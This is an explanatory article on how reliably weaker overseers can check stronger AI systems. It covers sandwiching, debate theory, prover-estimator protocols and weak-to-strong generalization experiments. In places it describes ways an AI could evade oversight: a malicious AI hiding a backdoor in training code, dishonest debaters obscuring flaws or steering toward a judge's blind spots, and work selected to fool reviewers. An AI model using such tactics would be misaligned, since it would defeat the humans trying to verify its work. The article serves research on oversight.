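# How the reliability of AI oversight depends on the capability gap between overseer and overseen

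## What oversight reliability and the capability gap are, and how each is measured

In AI oversight, a person or an AI system (the overseer) checks the work of another AI system (the overseen system). The overseer may grade answers, label examples, read code or watch for sabotage. Overseers have usually known their tasks at least as well as the systems they checked, but on a growing number of tasks they no longer do. The capability gap is how far the overseen system is ahead of the overseer on some stated measure. Oversight reliability is the probability that the overseer reaches the right verdict, or catches a flaw that is there, despite this gap.

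Researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. An older definition, from 2016, concerns how to train a model well when human attention is limited. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that limited attention will become a problem first, because the volume of AI output can exceed what reviewers can check long before that output is beyond expert understanding. That may well be right, but limited attention and a capability gap need different remedies. A reviewer who would find a bug in an hour but has only a minute needs more time. If there is a capability gap, the reviewer would miss the bug even with the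 full hour.

### Who oversees whom today

Much of the training of language models still relies on human raters, who compare or score a model's answers so that it can learn to give the kind they prefer. AI systems have taken over part of this work. In Constitutional AI, a model produces the feedback by following written principles, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) treats this as a partial substitute for continuous human judgment. AI has also taken over part of code review. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged as of May 2026, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged.

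The overseer can also be a human working with an AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), paid participants rated the factual accuracy of AI-written sentences, some of them with help from an AI fact-checking assistant. Outside the laboratory, the overseer is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, which is the situation *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) starts from. Researchers have designed more elaborate schemes for wide capability gaps, but Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production, so most of the evidence about these schemes comes from experiments.

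Having an overseer does not by itself make oversight reliable. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that guidelines and product messages tell users to audit, review and double-check, but the products give them almost no way to do so.

An overseer can sometimes check work reliably despite a wide capability gap. Anthropic gives each new model a piece of code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster; by April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview averaged a speedup of about 52 times. Anyone can verify that result by timing the code and running the checks. Oversight is harder when work can't be tested this way, as with a research plan, a legal argument or a claim that another system is safe.

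### Three things "reliable" can mean

A study that reports only verdict accuracy (the share of verdicts that are correct) or only flaw detection (the share of flaws caught) can make a useless overseer look reliable. Suppose five of 100 programs contain a hidden flaw. A reviewer who approves every program is right about 95 of them but catches no flaws, while one who rejects every program catches all five flaws but is wrong about the other 95.

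Accuracy also depends on how often the overseen system is right, which varies between the common experimental designs. In a consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer and a judge, meaning the overseer, decides whether to accept it. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, or one proposes and the other criticises, and the judge decides between them. Experimenters usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees scores 50%. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four questions each participant received, so always agreeing scores 75%. A judge with 70% accuracy therefore does better than always agreeing in the consultancy, but worse in the other study.

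Detection rates have a different weakness, which is that someone has to know where the flaws are. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a company plant flaws by instructing an AI system to sabotage its research, then count the share of attempts that its oversight catches. Anthropic used known failures instead, and found that automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. That figure covers only bugs that got past the earlier process and did enough damage for someone to trace them, so it leaves out flaws that nobody has found. It also doesn't include a false-alarm rate.

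Overseers' verdicts also serve as training data. What matters then is the quality of the trained model, which can be better or worse than the verdicts' accuracy suggests. Scattered errors may average out over many thousands of labels, and a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels sometimes outperforms the weaker model, which is called weak-to-strong generalization. It is usually scored by performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a fully supervised strong model that weak supervision closes. Consistent errors are worse than scattered ones because training can teach the model to produce the wrong answers that the judge accepts. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) measures how well judges decide without training a model on their decisions, and it calls the result a proxy.

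The capability gap is different from what Chan and colleagues call the "oversight gap", which is the difference between how much oversight a research process needs and how much it gets. A company that doesn't check its research can have a large oversight gap even when there is no capability gap.

### Ways of measuring the capability gap

The crudest measure is size, either the number of parameters in a model or the computing power used to train it. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) describes experiments in which smaller models label data for larger ones. Size suits such experiments because ability rises with size within one family of models. It is misleading for comparing models from different families or years, because the computing power needed to reach a given score tends to fall as methods improve, so a recent small model can beat an old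 large one. Size also can't be used to measure a human overseer's ability.

Accuracy on the task itself is a more direct measure of the gap and works for both people and models. If the overseer alone answers 55% of questions correctly and the overseen system 75%, the gap is 20 points. But the size of the gap depends on which questions are used and how they are asked. Easy questions can also hide a large gap, since two systems that score 98% and 99% look almost equal even if one is far better at harder questions.

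Some experimenters create the gap by withholding information. In one group of tasks used by Kenton and colleagues, the debaters can read an article and the judge cannot. This gap is easy to control, but it doesn't reflect a difference in skill, since the judge might be the same model as the debaters. Kenton and colleagues consider these tasks too narrow a test on their own, because superhuman AI would presumably also be ahead in reasoning and knowledge. Their other tasks give the judge and debaters the same information, so the only gap is in ability.

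General scales are meant to express a system's overall ability as one number. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses one such scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, but warns that progress may have been slower on tasks whose answers are hard to verify. The evaluation nonprofit METR rates tasks by how long they take people and measures how long a task a model can complete; Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported its latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The trend is steep for coding but less impressive for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same person can be far behind a model at programming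 and ahead of it at judging arguments, and a single number for the gap between them averages over this difference, which an overseer would want to exploit.

### The Elo formula

Elo ratings come from chess. They turn a record of wins and losses into a score for each player, such that the difference between two scores predicts how often each player wins. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, apply them to oversight by treating it as a game that the overseer wins if it stops or detects the other side. The overseer's chance of winning is

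$$P(\text{overseer wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_{\text{overseen}} - R_{\text{overseer}})/400}}$$

where each R is a rating. Equal ratings put a 1 in the second term of the denominator and give 50%. If the overseer is 200 points behind, the exponent is one half, ten to that power is about 3.16, and the overseer wins 1 game in 4.16, or 24%. At 400 points behind the chance is 1 in 11, about 9%, and at 800 it is 1 in 101. Every further 400 points divides the overseer's odds by ten. Only the difference counts, so the formula treats a gap between two feeble systems exactly like one of the same size between two brilliant ones.

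Engels and colleagues distinguish a model's general rating from its ratings within a given oversight game. The general rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people vote between pairs of answers, and they concede that it may partly reflect what people like. The ratings within a game come from playing every model against every other, and each model has one as overseer and another as adversary. A 400-point deficit implies that an overseer catches 9% of misbehaviour only if the ratings come from the game itself, because a game can favour one side. If hiding a flaw is hard and spotting it is easy, an overseer far behind in general ability still wins most of the time.

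Ratings based on a judge's decisions also reflect the judge's preferences. Kenton and colleagues rated debaters by how often each one persuaded a judge from Google's Gemini family, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored lower than its general ability would suggest. The researchers suspect that models favour arguments from related models.

### Standing in for superhuman AI

Researchers cannot yet run the most important experiment, in which people supervise a system that surpasses every expert, and nobody could grade the results if they did. One substitute is to have a weak model stand in for the human and a stronger model stand in for the superhuman system, on questions with known answers. Kenton and colleagues, for example, had Gemini Pro 1.5 argue before judges as weak as Gemma 7B, a small open model. This kind of test can be repeated millions of times. They acknowledge that it is unknown whether a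 person could follow a superhuman argument as well as a weak model follows a merely good one.

The other substitute still uses human overseers. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed "sandwiching", which uses a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. It tests whether the ordinary people, with whatever AI help they can arrange, can get expert-quality work out of the model. The experts take no part until the end, when they score the outcome. The non-experts are therefore in the position everyone would be in with a superhuman system, except that the experts still know the right answer.

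Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in which answer keys replaced the experts, and participants could chat with the model but not retrain it. Participants answered exam questions from the MMLU benchmark and questions about long stories from the QuALITY benchmark. They had five minutes for each story, which would take at least fifteen minutes to read.

| Accuracy in the experiment of Bowman and colleagues | MMLU | QuALITY |
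|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than either people or the model alone, but still fell well short of the experts. The MMLU column also shows that the measured accuracy gap depends on how the model is prompted. The model scored the same as the participants when asked directly, and eight points higher with better prompting. Although the participants and the directly prompted model had identical scores, together they reached 75%, so they must have gotten different questions wrong.

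That last point weakens the result as evidence about superhuman systems. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that participants on MMLU did worse when they talked to the model for more than one turn. Part of the gain could come from participants answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. This requires no skill at catching errors, and it stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows. In Recchia and colleagues' own experiment, on law, medicine and the grammar of the invented language Lojban, assisted participants scored 71% and the model alone scored 75%. The original experimenters also list as weaknesses that they showed participants the correct answer after each question and dropped two of the ten participants for doing too well unaided.

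Sandwiching experiments have since gone beyond multiple-choice questions. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), people without software expertise try to get a model to write the product specification they have in mind.

### Level, gain, and which side moved

An oversight method can be measured by its gain over baseline, which is how much it adds to what the same overseer achieves without it, or by the level of accuracy the overseer reaches with it. The gain shows whether the method works, and the level shows whether the oversight is safe to rely on. In a hypothetical case, watching a debate raises a weak judge's accuracy from 55% to 70% and a strong judge's from 80% to 83%. The weak judge gains five times as much (15 percentage points compared with 3), but the strong judge is still more reliable. Gains are often largest for the least accurate judges, because a judge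 near chance has the most room to improve.

The choice of baseline matters as much. If the overseen system in this example is right 75% of the time, the weak judge's 70% accuracy is much better than it would achieve alone, but worse than it would achieve by accepting every answer unread.

The capability gap can widen because the overseen system gets stronger or because the overseer is replaced with a weaker one. Kenton and colleagues tested both and found that accuracy generally fell when weaker judges assessed the same debaters, and was slightly higher when the same judge assessed stronger debaters. The second finding needs some caution because most of the debaters were no stronger than the judge, but the results are enough to rule out treating reliability as a function of the gap alone. In human oversight, the gap widens mainly because models improve from month to month and people do not.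 A company that assigns an older, trusted model to watch a newer one can choose its overseer. In nested oversight, each system that has been overseen successfully oversees a stronger one, so both the overseer and the overseen system change at each step.

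## Theory: when a weak checker can verify a stronger system

People who hope to oversee a more capable system usually start from the claim that checking work is easier than producing it. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of Sudoku, where solving a puzzle means trying many candidates but anyone can check a filled grid. If research, code and plans are like Sudoku in this way, an overseer much less capable than the system that produced them can still judge them reliably.

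For the argument to hold, checking must take less effort than producing the work, and two other conditions must be met. The overseer must be able to check the property that matters, not just something that usually accompanies it. Checking must also stay easy when the producer is trying to get bad work accepted, and most of the dispute is about this last condition.

### Is checking easier than producing?

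*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, which Jan Leike wrote while at OpenAI, argues that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Leike wanted AI systems to do most of the research on making AI safe and people to evaluate it. Computer science has a formal version of the claim. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems can't be solved quickly. Leike's evidence for less formal work includes peer review at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. A paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and perhaps 12 to review, yet two separate committees agree on 77% of decisions. That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5%, and committees can also both accept a bad paper.

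Leike himself gives exceptions. It's easy to write your signature but hard to tell whether a given squiggle is yours. A malicious AI could plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the randomness used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would approve the code. If the code is too dangerous to run before the review, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

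John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, denies that checking a solution is generally easier than finding one. He thinks the intuition comes from NP problems, whose solutions are by definition easy to check. His counterexample is writing a program that eventually stops, which anyone can do, even though no procedure can tell for every program whether it stops. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, replies that an overseer doesn't need such a procedure and can send back any program that doesn't obviously stop. Wentworth answers that an adversary will look for a program that seems obviously fine and isn't. Training can create the same problem without any malice. One reply to *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an earlier version of Leike's proposal, is that selecting research that looks good to reviewers also selects for research that fools them.

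Christiano has a better argument, which is that flaws can be easier to confirm than to find. It is very hard to tell whether a large program has a security hole but quite easy to confirm a correct report of one, so AI systems can look for holes and people can check the reports. Wentworth doubts that people always recognise a real flaw when someone points it out, and he notes that these failures would mostly go unnoticed. Even when people confirm reports correctly, they can't conclude that no holes remain unless they have reason to think the AI systems would have found them.

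Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of plans to build superhuman AI, argues that any AI output powerful enough to decisively change humanity's situation would work through consequences that people can't trace, so people couldn't check it. Machine-checked mathematical proofs show that superhuman work can be checked, but they settle only formal statements. Yudkowsky is talking about plans carried out in the world, whose effects an overseer would have to foresee.

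### Proofs from an untrusted prover

Complexity theorists have worked out when a weak checker can rely on a strong, possibly dishonest source. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a statement is true. An honest prover should succeed whenever the statement is true (completeness), and every prover should fail when it is false, except with a tiny probability (soundness).

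Suppose the verifier is colour-blind and the prover claims that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. The verifier holds the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls are the same colour, the prover can only guess, and will answer 20 rounds correctly about once in a million attempts. A more intelligent prover does no better, because it still can't see the coin. The verifier's reliability in this test therefore doesn't depend on the capability gap.

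Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. PSPACE contains NP and is probably much larger. Shamir's method requires the problem to be an explicit computation, which human judgment is not. Theorists model human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how it works. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that Shamir's result no longer holds when the computation consults an oracle.

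Chen and colleagues show that a single prover is enough when the conclusion would stay the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers changed, because the verifier can then spot-check the answers. If the conclusion tolerates 5% wrong answers, the verifier needs a modest multiple of 20 checks, however many answers the conclusion draws on. If the conclusion depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check them all, and earlier work by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan shows that no protocol avoids this in general.

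### Debate as a proof system

Adding a second prover with the opposite interest avoids the oracle problem. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems through zero-sum debates judged by a human.

Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that 1,024 expense items add up to $50,000. The other, Bob, says they don't, and the judge has no time to add them up. Alice has to give a subtotal for each half of the list, and the judge confirms that the two subtotals add up to $50,000. Bob picks the half that he says is wrong, Alice gives subtotals for each half of that, and so on. After ten rounds, the judge has done ten additions and has a single item left to check against its receipt. If the original total was false, at least one subtotal was false in every round, so Bob could follow the error to a false item. If it was true, Alice could give true subtotals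 throughout, and Bob would have no false one to pick.

Irving and colleagues proved that this kind of narrowing lets a judge that works in polynomial time decide every problem in PSPACE by watching a debate, even when the debate is about an oracle's answers. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Without a debate, such a judge can check solutions to NP problems if someone supplies them. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), adding cross-examination extends the debate result to a larger class, NEXP, in which even a written solution may be exponentially long. Cross-examination came out of 2019 research at OpenAI, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. A debater can question a copy of its opponent that hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so the opponent can't change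 its story to fit what was said there.

The theorem assumes that both debaters play optimally, which for PSPACE problems can take more computation than any real machine could do. Under this assumption, the gap between judge and debaters is not an obstacle, but there is also no gap between the debaters. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that a stronger debater may win even when arguing the worse side, and that a losing debater may complicate the debate on purpose, as losing Go players do.

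Irving and colleagues also doubted that every good argument can be reduced to something a judge can check. A sophisticated argument may depend on a concept the judge can't understand, and breaking the argument into smaller pieces won't help if every piece uses that concept.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In the expenses example, Bob knows which half is wrong. Beth Barnes pointed out in 2020 that a dishonest debater can keep an opponent from knowing this, a difficulty now called the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with prime numbers. Let x be the product of two different primes, each hundreds of digits long, and suppose Alice claims that x is prime. Both debaters can quickly show that she is wrong with a standard test, but neither can find the factors in a feasible time.

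Alice divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. Bob has to guess which one, with a one in ten chance of being right, and Alice then divides the range he chose into ten more. By the third round, the chance that he has guessed correctly every time is one in a thousand. The debate almost always ends at a number that doesn't divide x, so Alice wins. The verdict is wrong even though the judge has made no mistake and the debaters are equally capable. Such arguments also arose on their own in Barnes's experiments.

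The judge can't rule against Alice whenever Bob insists there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could then defeat any long argument, including a correct one.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the entire argument, down to steps that a human could judge. Its theorem assumes that such an argument exists and is short enough for a debater with realistic (polynomial) computing power to produce. It guarantees that an honest debater can then win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with far more computing power. The human still judges very little, because during training the debaters predict what a person would say about each step, and only the judge's own queries go to an actual person. However, Alice can no longer summarise her argument and wait for a challenge.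 For a software change, she would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, still narrows the debate but changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, splits the question into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice chooses which subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. Her reward depends on how far off he is in the direction she named. The last round uses a human judgment instead of Bob's estimate.

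In the prime-number example, Bob can now say that each of the ten claims has a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably choose a range without one, where Bob's estimate is only ten percentage points off. After another round he is off by about one point, so Alice earns almost nothing from an argument whose flaw she can't locate.

An honest Alice can win only if she can answer every subquestion that might come up and her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong. If two-thirds of the published studies support a drug and the conclusion is that a majority do, ρ is 4. If the conclusion depends on 99 subclaims all being true, ρ is 99.

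When both conditions hold, an honest Alice can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) over d levels of splitting, whatever Bob does. For any strategy that Alice uses, honest or not, there is a Bob who can hold her average reward to

$$\frac{\text{share of questions Alice answers correctly}}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta$$

where η is an error that Bob can shrink by computing more. Alice therefore does best by being right. Bob needs somewhat more computing power than Alice, and his work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per level, so each level must have only a few. The soundness guarantee is also an average over many questions, so it allows a wrong answer to win on some of them. An honest Alice whose only arguments are unstable loses, because the protocol can't tell them from dishonest ones.

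The original version of the main theorem was wrong. Chen, Li and Xun found that its definition of stability didn't support the proof, and the paper's July 2026 revision contains their correction.

### How many human judgments a debate needs

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how little of a debate the judge can read and still decide correctly. They call this minimum, measured in bits, the debate query complexity. In their basic protocol, Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, then the inputs and output of that step. For a computation with s steps, the judge reads log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 33 bits for a billion steps. For every problem that debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the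 logarithm of the input's length, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues put at around 20 for an input of a million bits.

These results assume that Bob is all-powerful and can go straight to the error. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, show what is lost when he can't. In their protocol, Bob works out from the structure of Alice's argument how sensitive it is to errors in its subclaims, using a measure equivalent to ρ. If the argument is too sensitive, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, favoring the ones that matter most, and the debate moves down a level.

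Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support a claim, when at most half do. She must then have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, so if Bob picks one from her two-thirds, he has at least a one in four chance of picking a misreported one. In general, he picks a misreported item with probability at least 1/ρ at each level, so over d levels he catches the lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and four levels, this lower bound is 1 in 256, and repeating the debate 1,177 times catches the lie at least 99% of the time. If each claim rested on 99 papers or subclaims at every level, checking everything would take about 96 million judgments.

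The guarantee holds for every question, and Bob never has to know which subclaim is false. He could be much less capable than Alice, as long as he understands the structure of her argument. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better while treating human judgment as a black box, because Bob and the judge together need on the order of ρ^d queries.

### When the judge is wrong

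The theorems about human judgment define the human's answers to the smallest questions as correct. Real judges make mistakes, and even random mistakes make a lying debater harder to detect. If the judge gets 1% of the final questions wrong, an honest Alice will lose about 12 of those 1,177 debates. A lying Alice who is caught no more often than the theorem guarantees will lose about 16, so it would take many more debates to tell them apart.

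Predictable mistakes are worse, because a dishonest debater can steer the debate toward them even if the judge is accurate on average. Suppose the judge in the expenses example always misreads one style of handwriting, which appears on ten of the 1,024 receipts, and reads the other 99% correctly. A dishonest Bob who knows this can steer the debate to one of those ten and beat an honest Alice every time. A more capable debater will probably know more of the judge's weak points, so this failure should get worse as the capability gap grows.

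Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) showed that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and suggested diverse juries as a remedy. A jury helps if its members make different mistakes. Three independent judges who are each right 90% of the time produce a correct majority 97% of the time, but if all three make the same mistakes, their majority is no more accurate than a single judge.

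In Carro and colleagues' jury experiments, the accuracy of human juries with confidence-weighted votes rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Enlarging AI juries from three members to seven made no reliable difference, and discussion helped mixed juries of seven but not juries made up of one model. The debaters argued for assigned statements and didn't search for the jurors' weak points, so the experiment doesn't test the worst case that worried Voudouris and colleagues. People have many such weak points, and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) cites evidence that even trained judges are prone to anchoring, hindsight bias and statistical errors.

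### Where the capability gap comes back

The judge's reliability is independent of the capability gap only if the judge can correctly answer whichever final question the debaters reach. The argument also has to break down into questions small enough for the judge to answer without becoming fragile, and training has to produce debaters that play the winning strategies. Equal ability between the debaters matters less than the 2018 theorem suggested, since Bob can sometimes sample instead of searching.

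The judge seems to fail first. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates on a logic task in which their strongest judge had picked the wrong side. The judge's own faulty logic caused 11 of these errors, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw. That counts against Christiano's premise that a flaw is easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out, at least for the AI judges of 2024. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that in two of five model pairings, judges checked much less for themselves once a critic had spoken.

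Even with a perfect judge, a larger capability gap usually means that more debates are needed to catch a lie reliably. A less capable judge needs smaller final questions, which usually means splitting the argument more times. In the example with ρ = 4, going from four levels to six cuts the guaranteed chance of catching a lie in 1,177 debates from 99% to 25%. Getting back to 99% would take nearly 19,000 debates.

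## Training experiments: strong models taught by weaker ones

Debates and interactive proofs are meant to get correct verdicts out of a weak overseer, whereas weak-to-strong generalization can tolerate some wrong ones because the trained model may turn out better than its labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using small language models in place of human overseers and large ones in place of superhuman AI. They argued that a model able to write complicated code probably already has some sense of whether the code does what the user wanted. If so, the overseer only has to show the model which question to answer, without teaching it anything new.

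### Supervisor, student and ceiling

The researchers first train a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels and have it label new examples. They then train a much larger model, the strong student, on the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score, the strong ceiling, represents the large model's full ability on the task. Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest.

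Performance gap recovered compares the three scores:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70%, and the ceiling, which is the student model's score when trained on correct labels, is 80%. The student has recovered half of the gap between supervisor and ceiling, so its PGR is 50%, and it is still 10 points below the ceiling. A student that scores the same as its supervisor has a PGR of zero.

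As students get stronger, weak supervision can leave more of their ability unused even if PGR stays constant. If the weak supervisor scores 60% and PGR is 50%, a student with a ceiling of 90% scores 75%, which is 15 points short of its ceiling. A stronger student with a ceiling of 100% scores 80%, which is 20 points short.

PGR also counts abilities the student had before fine-tuning as gains from weak supervision. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) tested models from the OLMo 2 family on multiple-choice questions about science and everyday social situations. The supervisor, with 1 billion parameters, averaged 43.1%. The student, with 13 billion, averaged 73.8% before fine-tuning, 74.7% after fine-tuning on the supervisor's labels and 81.2% after fine-tuning on correct labels. By the formula above, the student's PGR is 83% after fine-tuning on the supervisor's labels,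 but it would be 81% without any fine-tuning.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure recovery from the untrained student's score. By this measure, the 13-billion-parameter student improved only 12% as much with the weak labels as with correct ones, compared with 48% for a 7-billion-parameter student. PGR would have been almost the same for both students, at 83% and 85%. The choice of baseline can therefore affect whether weak supervision seems to become less effective as the gap widens.

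PGR becomes erratic when the ceiling is barely above the supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) includes a comparison in which the two were only 1.6 points apart. One training method there produced a student 3.5 points worse than its supervisor, a PGR of −218%.

### How PGR changed with the gap

Burns and colleagues tested models on three kinds of task. They turned 22 existing language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, into yes-or-no questions. In chess puzzles, the model had to find the best move. In reward modelling, it had to predict which of several chatbot answers people preferred, using data from the development of ChatGPT.

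| Task in the experiments of Burns and colleagues | PGR with plain training on weak labels | As the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | Above 20% even for the widest gaps, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero for the weakest supervisors, sometimes above 40% for narrow gaps | Falls |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Roughly constant |

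Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but a wider gap helped on language tasks and hurt on chess. With the weakest supervisors, larger chess students scored hardly better than smaller ones, although their ceilings were much higher. Training a series of progressively larger models, each supervising the next, helped on chess. Better supervisors raised performance gap recovered (PGR) on both tasks, so widening the gap by improving the student isn't equivalent to widening it by weakening the supervisor.

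The reward modelling result matters most for oversight, because chatbots learn from human judgments through reward models. PGR was low there even when the supervisor was only a little smaller than the student. Burns and colleagues concluded that current methods of training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They raised PGR by 10 to 20 points by first training the student on the text of the chatbot conversations, without telling it which answers people preferred. When they also stopped training at the best moment, PGR reached 30% to 40%, but they needed correct labels to choose that moment, and an overseer of superhuman AI wouldn't have those.

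### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

The stopping point matters because the student gradually learns the supervisor's mistakes along with the task. When the gap was wide, the reward modelling student's true accuracy rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. On the language benchmarks, stopping at the best moment would have added 15 points to PGR. With unlimited data, plain training should eventually produce a perfect copy of the supervisor, with a PGR of zero.

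Burns and colleagues tried to prevent this with an auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student for trusting its own answer when it disagrees with the label. EleutherAI, a research group that replicated the experiment on openly available models in 2024, gives its simplest form:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

Here f is the student's prediction, f_w is the supervisor's label and f̂ is the student's own prediction rounded to yes or no. CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from the target. The effect is the same as training on a weighted average of the two targets. Suppose α is 0.5, the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 70% and the student's prediction rounds to "no". The average probability of "yes" is 35%, so training pushes the student towards "no". If the supervisor is certain of "yes", the average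 is 50%, which favours neither answer.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students trained with this loss copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, and in a few cases they agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels they had trained on.

The confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training when the student was small, and it didn't help on some datasets where larger models do worse even with correct labels. In EleutherAI's replication, it beat plain training on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement wasn't statistically significant. EleutherAI notes that its models were in the size range where Burns and colleagues had also found little effect. In tests by Jeon and colleagues, the confidence loss did worse than plain training on six of seven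 combinations of models and text datasets.

The confidence loss helps only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with the supervisor. That is a reasonable assumption when a large model is judging the sentiment of a review. It is much less reasonable when the disagreement is about whether the student's own behaviour is acceptable, because the supervisor would then be training the student to overrule its supervisor on the questions where oversight matters most.

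### Replication and better labels

EleutherAI used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 model as the supervisor and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the student. PGR was positive on all 21 language datasets that could show a difference. On four others, every model was already almost perfect. Attempts to improve on this mostly failed. Having the trained student relabel its own data and training a fresh copy on the new labels didn't consistently help. Dropping examples whose labels disagreed with what a simple classifier found in the student's internal activations didn't consistently help either. EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already draw out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks.

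The supervisor can also contribute knowledge that the student lacks, because it has trained on correct labels for the task. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reuses EleutherAI's setup to study this complementary knowledge. It starts from the puzzle of how a student that scores 60% can reach 75% by learning from a supervisor that scores 70%. This is possible if the two get different questions right.

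Uzunoğlu and colleagues got better results by discarding labels that were probably wrong. They trained a small network to estimate, from the supervisor's activations, how likely each label was to be correct, then kept the labels with the highest estimates. This raised the share of the possible improvement that the 13-billion-parameter student recovered from 12% to 96%. Filtering helped less on chess, where it raised recovery in the same family from 70% to 76%.

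The small network needs correct labels for training, but these can come from another dataset of the same kind. A network trained on multiple-choice questions worked on other multiple-choice questions but did worse on other formats, such as chess. Using the method with human overseers would also require a substitute for their internal activations, such as a record of the kinds of question they tend to get wrong.

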